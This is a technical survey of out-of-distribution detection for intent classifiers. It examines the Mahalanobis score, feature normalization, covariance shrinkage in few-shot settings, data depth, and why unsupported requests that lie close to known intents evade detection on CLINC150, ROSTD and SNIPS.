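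Across the image models, a lower product $m|s|$ correlated with better detection for the Mahalanobis score and its marginal and relative variants. The set of models was limited, and Janiak and colleagues describe the product as a simplified summary.

They also used the product to decide how strongly to scale the features. Instead of dividing by the full length, they divide by a power of it:

$$\phi_\beta(h) = \frac{h}{\|h\|^\beta}$$

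Setting $\beta = 0$ leaves the features unchanged, and $\beta = 1$ scales them all to length one. Values in between shrink the differences in length without removing them. At $\beta = 0.5$, for example, vectors of length 16 and 25 become vectors of length 4 and 5. The best value varied widely between models and was sometimes negative, and a negative $\beta$ exaggerates the differences in length.

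To choose $\beta$ without OOD examples, Janiak and colleagues compute $m|s|$ on known data for values of $\beta$ from −2 to 2 and pick the value at the curve's most pronounced turning point. This rule is hard to justify from the correlation alone, because models with a low $m|s|$ tend to detect OOD examples well, but the rule usually picks a $\beta$ at which a model's $m|s|$ peaks. Janiak and colleagues acknowledge that the pattern between models need not hold within one, so the rule has to be justified by its results.

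The improvements are modest. Averaged over 12 image transformers and five OOD datasets, the share of OOD images accepted was 37.2% with the original features, 36.0% with unit-length features and 35.3% with the chosen $\beta$. Choosing $\beta$ helps mainly by avoiding harmful scaling. For one vision transformer, scaling to unit length raised the error from 35.7% to 38.7%, while the chosen $\beta$ kept it at 35.8%.

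### What a formal test adds

The Henze–Zirkler test is a formal test of whether data come from a multivariate Gaussian. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) applied it to the features of image classifiers in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, and it rejected the Gaussian hypothesis for every class at the 5% significance level. They cite this as a reason to use nearest-neighbour distances, which assume no particular distribution.

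The rejection is less informative than it sounds, because a formal test with enough data detects departures that are too small to matter. *Two-Way Is Better Than One* (2026) avoids another such test, Mardia's, on image features for this reason. The Henze–Zirkler test can also reject a true Gaussian when the sample is too small. *QAEncoder* (2024) reports such false rejections for artificial Gaussian samples with 768 dimensions. An intent in CLINC150 has 100 training requests with 768 features each, so this test would be a bad choice there. Quantile plots and comparisons of variances are more useful because they show the size and kind of departure.

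### What carries over to text

The evidence on text is indirect. No published study appears to have tested the features of a BERT-type encoder fine-tuned on intents for multivariate normality, or compared their class covariances using Müller and Hein's method. No one seems to have compared the Mahalanobis score on such features with and without scaling them to unit length, either.

The closest measurements come from *The Gaussian-Head OFL Family* (2026), a paper on training classifiers from summary statistics. It reports the skewness and excess kurtosis of each feature separately within each class. Skewness measures how lopsided a distribution is, and excess kurtosis measures how heavy its tails are. Both are zero for a Gaussian. The table shows the average absolute values for DistilBERT and the image network ResNet-18, neither of which was fine-tuned on the data in question.

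| Encoder | Data | Skewness | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 images | 1.69 | 4.22 |
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100 images | 1.91 | 5.64 |
| ResNet-18 | House numbers | 2.35 | 11.05 |
| DistilBERT | News by topic | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| DistilBERT | Encyclopedia entries by category | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| DistilBERT | Positive and negative film reviews | 0.27 | 0.57 |

The text features are far closer to Gaussian than the image features. The skewness and excess kurtosis for CIFAR-100 are close to those of an exponential distribution (2 and 6), which starts at its peak and has a long tail on one side. Unlike DistilBERT's features, ResNet's final features cannot be negative, which makes such lopsided shapes likely.

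However, individual features can look nearly Gaussian when the whole vector does not. In the earlier example, where half the requests deviated 20% less than a Gaussian and half 20% more, each feature would have an excess kurtosis of only 0.44, well within DistilBERT's range. Yet the Mahalanobis scores split into two groups hundreds of points apart. The varying feature vector lengths that caused problems with SwinV2 can be hidden in the same way, so the table cannot rule them out for text.

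Two other results on BERT provide little evidence about whether each class is Gaussian. *"Average" Approximates "First Principal Component"?* (2021) found that single features of pre-trained BERT matched a normal distribution almost perfectly in quantile plots, but these plots pooled all the data, so they reveal little about the shape of each class. *Picking BERT's Brain* (2020) found non-normal values, but it tested the distribution of values within one word's vector, not the distribution of each feature across examples.

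The evidence on a shared covariance is weaker still. *The Gaussian-Head OFL Family* also compares Gaussian classifiers on DistilBERT features, compressed to 256 dimensions. On news topics, accuracy was 88.9% with a shared covariance and 68.2% with separate ones. On encyclopedia entries, it was 98.3% and 92.3%. A shared matrix was also the best Gaussian option on CLINC150, but separate matrices were unlikely to do better there with so few requests per intent. A shared matrix can give higher accuracy even if the classes' covariances differ, because one matrix can be estimated more reliably than many. These results also measure classification accuracy, not OOD detection.

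Podolskiy and colleagues found that the class means in fine-tuned RoBERTa had nearly equal lengths, which suggests a milder problem than in SwinV2, where typical lengths differed strongly between classes. But these are lengths of averages, so single requests within an intent could still vary a lot in length. BERT and RoBERTa end each layer with a step that gives all vectors the same length and then rescales each feature by a learned amount. This doesn't guarantee similar lengths, since vision transformers have a similar final step and some of them still had widely varying lengths.

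Some evidence also suggests that text encoders use vector length to separate classes. *Estimating class separability of text embeddings with persistent homology* (2023) followed three small sentence encoders during fine-tuning on several classes. Scaling the vectors to unit length made the classes form clearer clusters, and the researchers concluded that the encoders were partly adjusting length to separate the classes.

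Developers can check their own encoder without OOD examples by plotting the feature lengths for each intent, or by counting how many intents the wrongly rejected requests come from. CLINC150 has 20 validation requests for each of its 150 intents. If a threshold rejects 5% of these requests at random, about 96 intents should have at least one rejection. A much smaller number would mean that the features of some intents vary more than the shared covariance allows, and that users with those requests get most of the false rejections.

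### Several clusters per intent

Some detectors drop the assumptions instead of trying to make the features fit them. The multi-cluster method of Xu and colleagues, which rejects requests that lie outside the boundary of every cluster, gives up the single Gaussian per intent as well as the shared covariance. It scales the feature vectors to unit length, finds two clusters per intent with the k-means algorithm, and gives each cluster $c$ its own radius:

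$$r_c = \text{mean distance} + \lambda \times \text{standard deviation of the distances}$$

The distances are measured from the cluster's training requests to its centre and scaled by the cluster's own variances. An intent whose requests are spread out therefore no longer needs the same threshold as one whose requests are close together.

The gains over the best competing method were largest on Banking77, a set of 77 closely related banking intents. With half the intents known, F1 on unknown requests was 88.2, compared with 79.9 for the runner-up. On CLINC150 in the same setting, the scores were 92.0 and 90.1. Xu and colleagues did not compare two clusters with one, so the improvement may come from the encoder or from the separate variances.

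The boundaries are also tight. Xu and colleagues set $\lambda = 0.5$ on CLINC150. If the distances in a cluster are roughly normal, about 31% of its own training requests lie beyond the resulting radius, though some may fall inside another cluster. This may partly explain why the full system did poorly on known requests. With three quarters of the intents known, its F1 on them was 66.3, compared with 89.0 for the best competitor. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the small models that sort the accepted requests. A wider radius would probably be better for an assistant that mostly receives supported requests.

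### Data depth

*Beyond Mahalanobis-Based Scores for Textual OOD Detection* (Colombo, Gomes and colleagues, 2022) replaces the distance with data depth, a measure of how central a point is in a cloud of data. The detector projects the new text and the training texts of its predicted class onto a random direction, finds the share of training texts on each side of the new one, and keeps the smaller share. The depth is the average of that share over many directions. A text in the middle of its class gets a depth near 0.5, and one outside the class in every direction gets 0. The method doesn't assume that the features are Gaussian or that classes share a covariance, and it doesn't require inverting a matrix.

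But depth also doesn't divide by the variance in each direction. In the two-dimensional example, the depth within "transfer money" is about 0.26 for point A and 0.35 for point B. Depth therefore ranks B as the more typical request, even though B is five standard deviations from the center in the second feature. Most random directions mix both features, and the first varies so much that it hides the shift in the second. Euclidean distance has the same weakness here, and low-variance directions seem to carry much of the signal in fine-tuned RoBERTa.

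Colombo and colleagues tested the method on BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa, fine-tuned on four text classification tasks. The table shows the average AUROC over all encoders, tasks and OOD datasets.

| Features | Mahalanobis | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 93.8% | 92.6% |
| Average of all layers | 81.2% | 97.0% |

On the last layer alone, the Mahalanobis score was slightly better than the depth score. The depth score did better with every other choice of features tested, such as all layers joined end to end (96.1% against 90.4%). Combining layers improved the depth score's results but made the Mahalanobis score's worse. Colombo and colleagues suggest that the Gaussian assumption may be too strong for combined layers. They did not test this directly, and their Mahalanobis baseline differs slightly from the usual score because it uses the predicted class instead of the nearest one.

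None of the four tasks was intent classification, and the OOD texts always came from other datasets. TREC, a set of short questions sorted into six types, was the closest to the requests an assistant receives. It was also the only task on which the Mahalanobis score on the last layer beat depth with averaged layers, by 99.0% to 97.6%.

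## Estimating the covariance from limited data

The Mahalanobis score, unlike data depth, requires a covariance matrix. For 768 features, this matrix has 295,296 free entries (768 variances and 294,528 covariances between pairs of features). Using a separate matrix for each of CLINC150's 150 intents would require estimating about 44 million entries from a training set that contains 11.5 million feature values.

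The rank of a covariance matrix is the number of independent directions in which the data vary. Subtracting the class mean removes one direction, so the 100 training requests for a CLINC150 intent give a matrix of rank at most 99. Pooling $N$ requests from $K$ intents raises the limit to $N - K$, or 14,850 for 15,000 requests and 150 intents, far more than the 768 needed for full rank. Developers therefore have a practical reason to share one matrix even if the intents have different covariances. *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022) uses a shared matrix because small classes cause numerical problems.

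Image studies disagree about how much using a separate covariance matrix for each class harms detection. In *A statistical framework for efficient out of distribution detection* (2021), separate matrices made detection much worse than a shared one on CIFAR-100, which has 500 training images per class. Maciejewski, Walkowiak and Szyc (2022), in *Out-of-distribution Detection in High-dimensional Data Using Mahalanobis Distance*, found that neither approach was consistently better. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 images per class, separate matrices raised the AUROC from 78.2% to 85.9% when the OOD images came from CIFAR-100, but lowered it from 91.1% to 89.3% when they were house numbers.

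There is also a compromise. Linderman, Chen and Linderman (2025), in *A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection*, pull each class's own matrix $\hat\Sigma_k$ towards the shared one. Apart from a small term for the uncertain class mean, the estimate is

$$\Sigma_k \approx \frac{m\,\Sigma + N_k \hat\Sigma_k}{m + N_k}$$

The method weights the shared matrix as if it came from $m$ extra examples, and estimates $m$ from the data. On CIFAR-10, this raised the near-OOD AUROC from 89.8% to 90.6%. On ImageNet, with 768 features and more than 1,000 images in a typical class, it lowered the AUROC from 79.3% to 70.7%, which Linderman and colleagues attribute to overfitting. The risk of overfitting is much greater for an intent with only 100 requests.

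### When even the pooled matrix has gaps

A new assistant may have only five or ten requests per intent (the "5-shot" and "10-shot" settings). Five requests for each of ROSTD's 12 intents make 60 in total, and subtracting the 12 class means limits the pooled covariance matrix to a rank of 48. For CLINC150, the limit is 600 with five requests per intent and the full 768 with ten. Talur and colleagues, who studied these settings, print a formula that subtracts the overall mean instead of the class means. That raises the 5-shot limits to 59 for ROSTD and 749 for CLINC150, both still below full rank.

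A matrix without full rank has no inverse. The usual substitute is the pseudo-inverse, which inverts the eigenvalues above zero and ignores the rest:

$$\Sigma^{+} = \sum_{j:\, \lambda_j > 0} \frac{v_j v_j^\top}{\lambda_j}$$

The weight of a direction grows as its variance shrinks, but drops to zero when the variance reaches zero. A request's score therefore doesn't change, however far the request deviates along a direction in which the training requests did not vary. This is a serious loss because unfamiliar text often differs from the training requests in those low-variance directions.

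Suppose the two-dimensional example had only two training requests per intent, and all four happened to have 0.1 as their second feature: (3, 0.1), (5, 0.1), (−3, 0.1) and (−5, 0.1). The second feature would then have no variance. Point B at (4, 0.5), which scored 25 with the full data, would score 0 and be treated as a perfect match for "transfer money".

### The same encoder with a better matrix

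Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *No True State-of-the-Art?*, had already found that the Mahalanobis score performs worse with less training data. They compared detectors on 16 pairs of ID and OOD image sets. The score beat ODIN on 12 pairs when they used all the training images, but on only 3 when they used a tenth of them. They attributed the drop to the covariance estimate.

That explanation is doubtful for their own experiment. A tenth of CIFAR-10 is still 5,000 images, far more than the network's 512 features, so the pooled covariance matrix had full rank. They also retrained the network on the smaller set, and worse features could have produced the same result.

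In their ROSTD experiment, Talur and colleagues kept the encoder fixed and changed only the number of requests used to estimate the covariance matrix. Increasing that number from 60 to about 30,000 raised the AUROC from 85.0% to 98.9%. At a threshold that keeps 95% of the known requests, the share of OOD requests accepted fell from 75.4% to 4.9%. The poorer detection with 60 requests therefore came from the covariance estimate, not from the features.

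Nearly all of the 30,000 requests were also new to the encoder, which might have helped regardless of their number. But the AUROC rose steeply as the sample grew to about 400 requests and only slightly after that, so the number of requests evidently matters. A full-rank covariance estimate does not seem essential, since 400 requests cover at most 388 of the 768 directions.

### Shrinkage and diagonal estimates

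A developer with 60 requests can't compute a matrix from 30,000, but can fill the gaps with a guess. Shrinkage mixes the estimated matrix with a multiple of the identity matrix $I$:

$$\Sigma_{\text{shrunk}} = (1-\alpha)\,\Sigma + \alpha\,\bar\lambda\, I, \qquad \bar\lambda = \frac{\text{tr}(\Sigma)}{d}$$

Here $\bar\lambda$ is the average eigenvalue. The eigenvectors stay the same, and each eigenvalue $\lambda_j$ becomes $(1-\alpha)\lambda_j + \alpha\bar\lambda$. Talur and colleagues set $\alpha = 0.1$ throughout, which gives a direction with zero estimated variance a tenth of the average variance. The matrix then has an ordinary inverse.

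In the example with four training requests, the variances become 0.95 and 0.05. Point B then scores 3.2 instead of 0, which is higher than point A (about 1.3) but still well below point C (17).

Shrinkage distorts the scores when there is enough data, because a fixed $\alpha$ raises the estimated variance in directions where the variance really is low, as well as in those where the sample shows none. With all eight requests, the variances were 1 and 0.01, and shrinkage changes the second to about 0.06. Point B's score falls from 25 to 4.2, so B now ranks below C, although it had the highest score of the three before shrinkage.

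The Ledoit–Wolf method sets $\alpha$ from the data by minimising the expected squared error between the shrunk matrix and the true one, so it shrinks less as the sample grows. This $\alpha$ may not be the best for detection, because large eigenvalues dominate the squared error, while the Mahalanobis score depends on the inverse matrix, where small eigenvalues matter most.

The diagonal estimate, which Talur and colleagues call the Van Ness estimator, keeps the 768 variances and sets every covariance to zero. It is invertible as long as every feature varies, but it can't represent a direction that combines several features.

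Talur and colleagues compared these estimates with MSP and with the energy score, $-\log \sum_k e^{z_k}$, which uses the overall logit size that softmax discards. They repeated each experiment 20 times with new random training requests. They posted the paper in September 2026, but it dates from 2023 and so doesn't include later detectors. The table shows the average AUROC in percent and the maximum possible rank of the pooled matrix.

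| Dataset | Requests per intent | Rank at most | Uncorrected | Diagonal | Shrinkage | Energy | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROSTD, coarse | 5 | 12 | 71.4 | 94.8 | 94.9 | 93.4 | 93.0 |
| SNIPS | 5 | 20 | 76.6 | 90.5 | 90.2 | 88.9 | 89.3 |
| ROSTD | 5 | 48 | 85.1 | 93.9 | 94.4 | 93.9 | 92.1 |
| CLINC150 | 5 | 600 | 94.3 | 94.4 | 94.8 | 95.0 | 94.1 |
| ROSTD, coarse | 10 | 27 | 87.2 | 96.0 | 96.5 | 95.4 | 94.6 |
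| SNIPS | 10 | 45 | 85.3 | 90.6 | 90.7 | 89.8 | 89.3 |
| ROSTD | 10 | 108 | 94.4 | 96.8 | 97.4 | 97.0 | 95.3 |
| CLINC150 | 10 | 768 | 96.1 | 95.7 | 96.1 | 96.0 | 95.3 |

The gain from shrinkage is about 24 points at a rank of 12, half a point at 600 and nothing at full rank. With this little data, the choice among the three methods hardly matters. Ledoit–Wolf never differed from the fixed $\alpha$ by more than 0.1 points, and the diagonal estimate stayed within 0.6 points of it.

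Shrinkage has a much smaller advantage over other detectors. It beat the energy score by 0.4 to 1.5 points on SNIPS and the two versions of ROSTD, where results typically varied by 1 to 6 points between repeats. On CLINC150 the two methods were practically tied. The energy score needs no covariance matrix, so a developer with five requests per intent could reasonably use it instead.

Shrinkage is also common with images. *SSD* (2021) used it to model OOD images from one or five examples per class, after adding slightly altered copies of those examples. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (2026) still applies Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage to a shared covariance.

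*ReMaD* (2026) instead treats low-variance directions as noise and drops them, keeping the highest-variance ones up to a 95% cut-off. This avoids dividing by tiny, unreliable variances, but a similar cut removed much of the signal in Rippel and colleagues' defect detector. I expect this approach to be a poor choice for a fine-tuned intent encoder with plenty of data.

### Errors that remain at full rank

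A matrix with full rank can still be a poor estimate. If the features are Gaussian and every class has $n$ training requests, the expected score of a new request from a known class, measured from its own class mean, is

$$d \cdot \frac{N}{N - K - d - 1} \cdot \left(1 + \frac{1}{n}\right)$$

The fraction comes from error in the covariance and the last factor from error in the class mean. For the training requests, the average squared distance is exactly $d$. With all of CLINC150, new requests would average about 826 instead of 768. The chi-squared threshold of 834, which should reject 5% of known requests, would reject more than 40%. With ten requests per intent, the average would be about 2,180.

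Yet the uncorrected score reached 96.1% on CLINC150 with ten requests per intent. On average, the estimation error multiplies the scores of known and OOD requests by similar amounts, so it invalidates a theoretical threshold but harms the ranking much less.

Maciejewski and colleagues demonstrated the effect with artificial Gaussian data in 2,000 dimensions, where a typical point lies about 45 standard deviations from the mean. When they estimated the covariance matrix from 5,000 points, new points from the same distribution lay so far from the mean that an OOD point had to be more than 62 standard deviations away to be distinguishable. With 20,000 points, this threshold fell to 50. Far-OOD points were easy to detect in both cases, but near-OOD points could not be told apart from the new ID points.

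Another simulation had two classes of 1,000 points each and a shared covariance, which left the estimated matrix two short of full rank. The AUROC was about 50%, no better than guessing. A matrix close to full rank may be especially bad because some of its eigenvalues are tiny by chance, and the distance gives their directions enormous weights.

They also tried the minimum covariance determinant, an estimator that resists outliers by fitting only the most tightly packed part of the data. It widened the gap between training points and new ones. Talur and colleagues also call their estimators "robust", but they mean robust to small samples rather than to outliers.

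### Training features or held-out ones

The encoder adds another difference between training requests and new ones. In *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022) found that image features usually collapse onto their class means for training images but not for test images. When this happens, the covariance of the training features understates the spread of the features of new inputs.

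Maciejewski and colleagues compared the distances of training and test images to their class means in real image networks, using a statistic that is larger when the average distances differ more clearly. On CIFAR-10, the statistic was 40.1 with separate covariances, 8.8 with a shared covariance, and 8.9 with Euclidean distance, which uses no covariance. Most of the gap that remains with a shared covariance therefore probably comes from the network's features rather than from errors in the covariance matrix.

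If overfitting shrank the clusters equally in all directions, a new threshold would correct for it. But overfitting may shrink them more in some directions than in others. If new requests in the two-dimensional example had a standard deviation of 0.5 in the second feature, compared with 0.1 for the training requests, point B would be an ordinary request but would still score 25.

One remedy is to compute the means and the covariance from validation data. *Contrastive Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pretrained Transformers* (Zhou, Liu and Chen, 2021) does this for RoBERTa-large, and *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) does it for brain recordings. But validation sets are small. Zhou and colleagues had 545 validation questions for TREC and 872 film-review sentences, both fewer than RoBERTa-large's 1,024 features, so they needed a pseudo-inverse.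 With ordinary cross-entropy training, the AUROC was still 99.0% for TREC and 96.9% for the film reviews, but the OOD texts came from entirely different tasks.

CLINC150's 3,000 validation requests would be enough for full rank, but a developer would have to split them between estimating the covariance and setting the threshold. If the same requests did both, the formula above implies that their squared distances would average 768 while those of new requests averaged about 1,160, and the detector would reject almost everything. None of these studies compares training and validation features on the same encoder, so it is unclear whether the cleaner estimate from validation features is worth the smaller sample.

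### Adjusting the matrix for each input

Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration*, change the covariance at test time, so far only for images. They worry that outliers in the training data inflate the variance in some directions and hide OOD inputs there. For each new input, they scale the features to unit length, take the part $h_r$ that lies along the low-variance directions, and replace $\Sigma$ with $\Sigma - h_r h_r^\top$. They aim to reduce the variance in the input's own direction and so increase its distance.

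The algebra does not quite support this account. Write $r = h - \mu_k$ and $p = h_r^\top \Sigma^{-1} h_r$. Then

$$r^\top (\Sigma - h_r h_r^\top)^{-1} r = r^\top \Sigma^{-1} r + \frac{(r^\top \Sigma^{-1} h_r)^2}{1 - p}$$

The distance grows only if $p$ is below 1. Guo and colleagues rely on $p$ being far above 1, and their measurements on ImageNet confirm this. The last term is then negative, so the adjustment lowers the distance. Any benefit must come from something else, perhaps the reduced variation among the scores of ID images that their plots show.

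On ImageNet, the method raised the AUROC from 68.4% to 87.4% for a ResNet-50, but by at most one point for three of the four transformers tested and not at all for the fourth. For the ResNet, a baseline with unit-length features and no adjustment already reached 82.5%. The method also can't repair a matrix without full rank, because subtracting from a variance of zero adds no information about that direction.

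### More intents, less room

Adding intents helps the covariance estimate because every intent contributes to the shared matrix. With ten requests per intent, the matrix has a rank of at most 27 for three CLINC150 intents and at most 180 for 20. Talur and colleagues trained RoBERTa on subsets of the intents and found that shrinkage was far better than the uncorrected score with few intents, but that the two converged as the number of intents grew.

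Detection nevertheless became harder with more intents. Talur and colleagues found that the average Euclidean distance from an OOD request to the nearest class mean fell by 20% when the number of intents rose from three to 20, and was 37% lower with all 150. They explain that the known intents crowd the space and leave more requests near the boundary with OOD ones.

Some of the fall is automatic, because the smallest of 150 distances will usually be smaller than the smallest of three. The fall would also do no harm if the known requests moved closer to their own means in the same proportion, but Talur and colleagues do not report whether they did. Their error rates rose even with a new threshold for each number of intents, so their suggestion that crowding causes errors in detectors with a fixed threshold can't be the whole explanation. A developer who adds intents should still set a new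 threshold, because the old one may accept more OOD requests.

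## Requests that lie close to the known intents

Crowding brings out-of-distribution (OOD) requests closer to the known intents on average. Some OOD requests would be close anyway, because they ask for something very similar to a supported action. Podolskiy and colleagues call these the greatest challenge for the Mahalanobis score and give the example of an assistant that supports only one of two related actions.

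### How an unsupported request ends up in a known cluster

CLINC150 has an intent called "text", which covers only sending a text message. Podolskiy and colleagues found that a detector using the Mahalanobis score on a fine-tuned RoBERTa wrongly accepts "read my friend's text message". They do not trace the cause, but the training objective may explain it.

1. Words like "text" and "message" are probably enough to tell this intent from the other 149.

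2. The cross-entropy loss falls as the encoder gives all the training requests for "text" similar features, however they word the action. No label depends on the difference between sending and reading, so the encoder has no reason to keep it.

3. The new request contains the same cues, so its feature vector lands near the mean of "text".

4. The Mahalanobis score is low, and the assistant tries to send a message.

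The request for a pancake recipe is easier to catch because it has few cues in common with the bank's intents.

Shrinking a distinction is not enough to hide it from the Mahalanobis score, which divides by the variance in each direction. The distinction also has to become small compared with other variation in the same direction. Suppose that requests to read a message differ from requests to send one by $\delta$ along some direction. The known requests vary in how they express the action, with standard deviation $s$, and unrelated differences add variation with standard deviation $\sigma$. If fine-tuning multiplies everything to do with the action by $\varepsilon$, the difference between reading and sending adds this much to the score:

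$$\frac{\varepsilon^2 \delta^2}{\varepsilon^2 s^2 + \sigma^2}$$

With $\delta = 1$ and $s = \sigma = 0.1$, it adds 50 before fine-tuning ($\varepsilon = 1$), about 1 when $\varepsilon = 0.1$, and nothing when $\varepsilon = 0$. Without the unrelated variation, $\varepsilon$ would cancel and the shrinkage would do no harm.

### Lost information and badly used information

If two requests have the same feature vector, every score computed from that vector is the same for both. The maximum softmax probability (MSP), relative Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores therefore can't be used to distinguish the two requests.

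This puts a ceiling on detection. Suppose that a share $q$ of the OOD requests have features distributed exactly like those of known requests, and that a detector separates the rest perfectly. An OOD request from the first group gets a higher score than a random known request half the time, so the AUROC is at most

$$(1 - q) + \frac{q}{2} = 1 - \frac{q}{2}$$

If $q$ is 40%, for example, no score can exceed 80%.

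An experiment on images comes close to the extreme case. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network on three CIFAR-10 classes, airplanes, cats and trucks, and showed it dogs. The Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 53.7%, barely above chance. The network had never needed to tell dogs from cats, and their features largely overlapped.

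A low AUROC may mean that the features have lost the relevant information or that the score uses it badly. Li and colleagues tried to separate these two causes on image networks trained on ImageNet. Even a linear classifier trained on the features of both known and OOD images could not fully separate the harder OOD sets. They then computed the Mahalanobis score on only the principal components that worked best for each OOD set, which raised its AUROC by more than 10 points on average. For the two vision transformers, this closed nearly the whole gap to the linear classifier.

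So the original score left much of the information in the features unused. However, finding the right components required OOD examples, and for one of the transformers, the components that worked best on one OOD set made detection worse on others. Li and colleagues call the linear classifier's errors irreducible, which is too strong because a nonlinear classifier might do better on the same features.

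Information can also disappear after the features are computed. Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) propose in *COSTARR* that small weights learned in training suppress information that would help image classifiers tell known classes from unknown ones. Their detector needed features from both before and after this suppression to work well. The Mahalanobis score uses the features before the classification layer, so it should avoid any loss there.

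In text, a distance can even rank inputs backwards, scoring OOD inputs as closer to the training data than in-distribution ones. Saghir (2026), in *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, used nine numbers to summarise how a text's representation changes across the layers of a small language model, then fitted one Gaussian to these numbers for ordinary tweets. When hateful tweets of similar length served as the OOD inputs, the distance had an AUROC of 44.4%, below the 50% expected by chance. A linear classifier trained on labelled examples of both kinds reached 64.4% with the same nine numbers.

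The average squared distance of a group explains how this can happen. If the group has mean $\nu$ and covariance $C$, then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(h-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h-\mu)\right] = (\nu-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (\nu-\mu) + \text{tr}(\Sigma^{-1} C)$$

The first term measures how far the group's centre is from the known mean, and the second measures how spread out the group is. The hateful tweets had a more distant centre but were less spread out, so many of them were closer to the known mean than ordinary tweets were.

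With 768 features, a slightly smaller spread can offset a large shift in the mean. If the standard deviation of requests for an unknown intent were 10% lower in every direction than that of known requests, their spread would contribute 622 to the average squared distance instead of 768. Their mean could then be 12 standard deviations from the nearest class mean without raising their average score above that of known requests.

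It is unclear how often the ranking is backwards for intents. Saghir did not fine-tune the model, and the ranking was not backwards for spam or for prompts designed to bypass a model's safety rules. Fine-tuning compresses the known requests, which should make a backward ranking less likely.

### Errors on the intent datasets

Wrong labels cause the worst errors that Podolskiy and colleagues found on CLINC150, such as a request for today's weather forecast that is marked as out-of-scope. *Agentic Clustering* (2026) lists the same request, along with some mislabelled requests among the known intents. Five requests to change the name on a credit card account have the label for changing a PIN, and three about a lost school report card have the label "report lost card". A detector would be right to reject these eight requests, but the benchmark would count each rejection as a false alarm.

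Podolskiy and colleagues also mention a question about Jennifer Aniston's age, which the model assigned to the intent for asking the assistant how old it is. They discuss the question alongside the labelling errors, but its out-of-scope label is correct. The error looks like the same failure as with the text message, because "how old" is probably enough to identify the known intent.

The number of wrong labels is not reported. If 1% of the requests labeled OOD belonged to known intents, an otherwise perfect detector would lose about half a point of AUROC. RoBERTa with the Mahalanobis score is 1.6 points short of 100%, so a few wrong labels could explain a noticeable part of its error.

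On ROSTD, the detector again confused OOD requests with known intents of similar meaning. It also made errors on known test requests worded differently from the training requests.

On SNIPS, the results depend on which intents are unknown. Detection gets much worse when the intent for searching for film screenings is known but the similar intent for searching for creative works is not. Podolskiy and colleagues explain that the other known intents do not provide enough supervision for the encoder to learn exactly what the film-screening intent means. With five known and two unknown intents, there are 21 ways to choose the unknown pair, and 10 of them leave one of these two similar intents known and the other unknown.

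At the threshold that catches 95% of OOD requests, the detector rejected 12.3% of known requests on SNIPS, with a standard deviation of 10.3 points between runs. On CLINC150, where the OOD requests are the same in every run, it rejected 6.8%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

More training data does not seem to remove this variation. When Talur and colleagues increased the number of training requests per intent from five to ten, the standard deviation of the AUROC with shrinkage fell from 2.9 to 1.2 points on ROSTD. On SNIPS, where they drew new unknown intents for every run, it rose from 3.3 to 4.5.

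### Holding out a class from the same dataset

Zhou and colleagues ran both an easy and a hard test on the same kind of model. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on each of four datasets: two of film reviews, the TREC questions and 20 Newsgroups. In the easy test, the OOD texts came from other tasks, including translation datasets and pairs of sentences written for a reasoning task. With ordinary cross-entropy training, the Mahalanobis score averaged an AUROC of 98.5%, compared with 94.1% for MSP.

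In the hard test, one randomly chosen class of TREC or 20 Newsgroups was left out of training, and its texts served as the OOD inputs. The results are averages over five trials. The last two columns show the share of OOD texts accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of the known texts.

| Known texts | OOD texts | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, Mahalanobis | Accepted, MSP | Accepted, Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
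| TREC | Other tasks | 98.1% | 99.0% | 7.6% | 2.7% |
| TREC | Held-out question type | 73.7% | 75.5% | 56.5% | 56.1% |
| 20 Newsgroups | Other tasks | 94.6% | 98.3% | 30.5% | 7.3% |
| 20 Newsgroups | Held-out topic | 76.4% | 77.2% | 80.7% | 74.1% |

Most of the Mahalanobis score's advantage disappears in the hard test. On 20 Newsgroups, switching from MSP to the Mahalanobis score removed about two thirds of the wrongly ordered pairs when the OOD texts came from other tasks, but only about 3% when they came from a held-out topic.

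Training for tighter clusters did little to help with texts close to the known classes. Zhou and colleagues added a loss that pulls texts of the same class together and pushes different classes apart. With OOD texts from other tasks, this reduced the average share accepted from 7.3% to 1.7%. With a held-out question type, however, the share rose from 56.1% to 61.3%, although the AUROC improved by about a point. Such a loss can separate the known classes more clearly without teaching the encoder anything about a class it has never seen.

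Part of the gap between the two tests may have other causes. Texts from other tasks can differ in length as well as content, and length alone can make a detector look good. In Saghir's experiments, a different detector's AUROC for spam fell from 91.9% to 53.0% after he matched the lengths of the messages. The covariance matrix was also unreliable on TREC, because Zhou and colleagues estimated it from fewer validation questions than features. But 20 Newsgroups had enough validation texts, and the score did almost as badly there.

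Uppaal and colleagues measured 87.7% on held-out news categories. This is about 10 points higher, probably because they kept similar categories on the same side of the split.

### Unsupported requests in a known domain

While neither of Zhou and colleagues' held-out tests used intents, Zhang and colleagues built tests from held-out banking intents. They withheld five of the 15 intents in each of CLINC150's "Banking" and "Credit cards" domains, choosing ones that resembled some of the ten they kept. For example, they withheld "freeze account" but kept "account blocked". They also withheld 27 of Banking77's 77 intents at random, and used CLINC150's ordinary out-of-scope requests for comparison.

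They fine-tuned five encoders and rejected requests whose top softmax probability was below a threshold. They chose a separate threshold for each type of unknown request, using development data that included unknown requests. The table shows their results for RoBERTa with ten training requests per intent. A known request counts as correct only if the system accepts it and assigns the right intent.

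| Known intents | Unknown requests | Known requests correct | Unknown requests caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 in banking | Similar banking intents | 76.6% | 86.4% |
| 10 in banking | CLINC150 out-of-scope | 89.2% | 95.6% |
| 10 on credit cards | Similar card intents | 81.0% | 83.9% |
| 10 on credit cards | CLINC150 out-of-scope | 87.5% | 94.6% |
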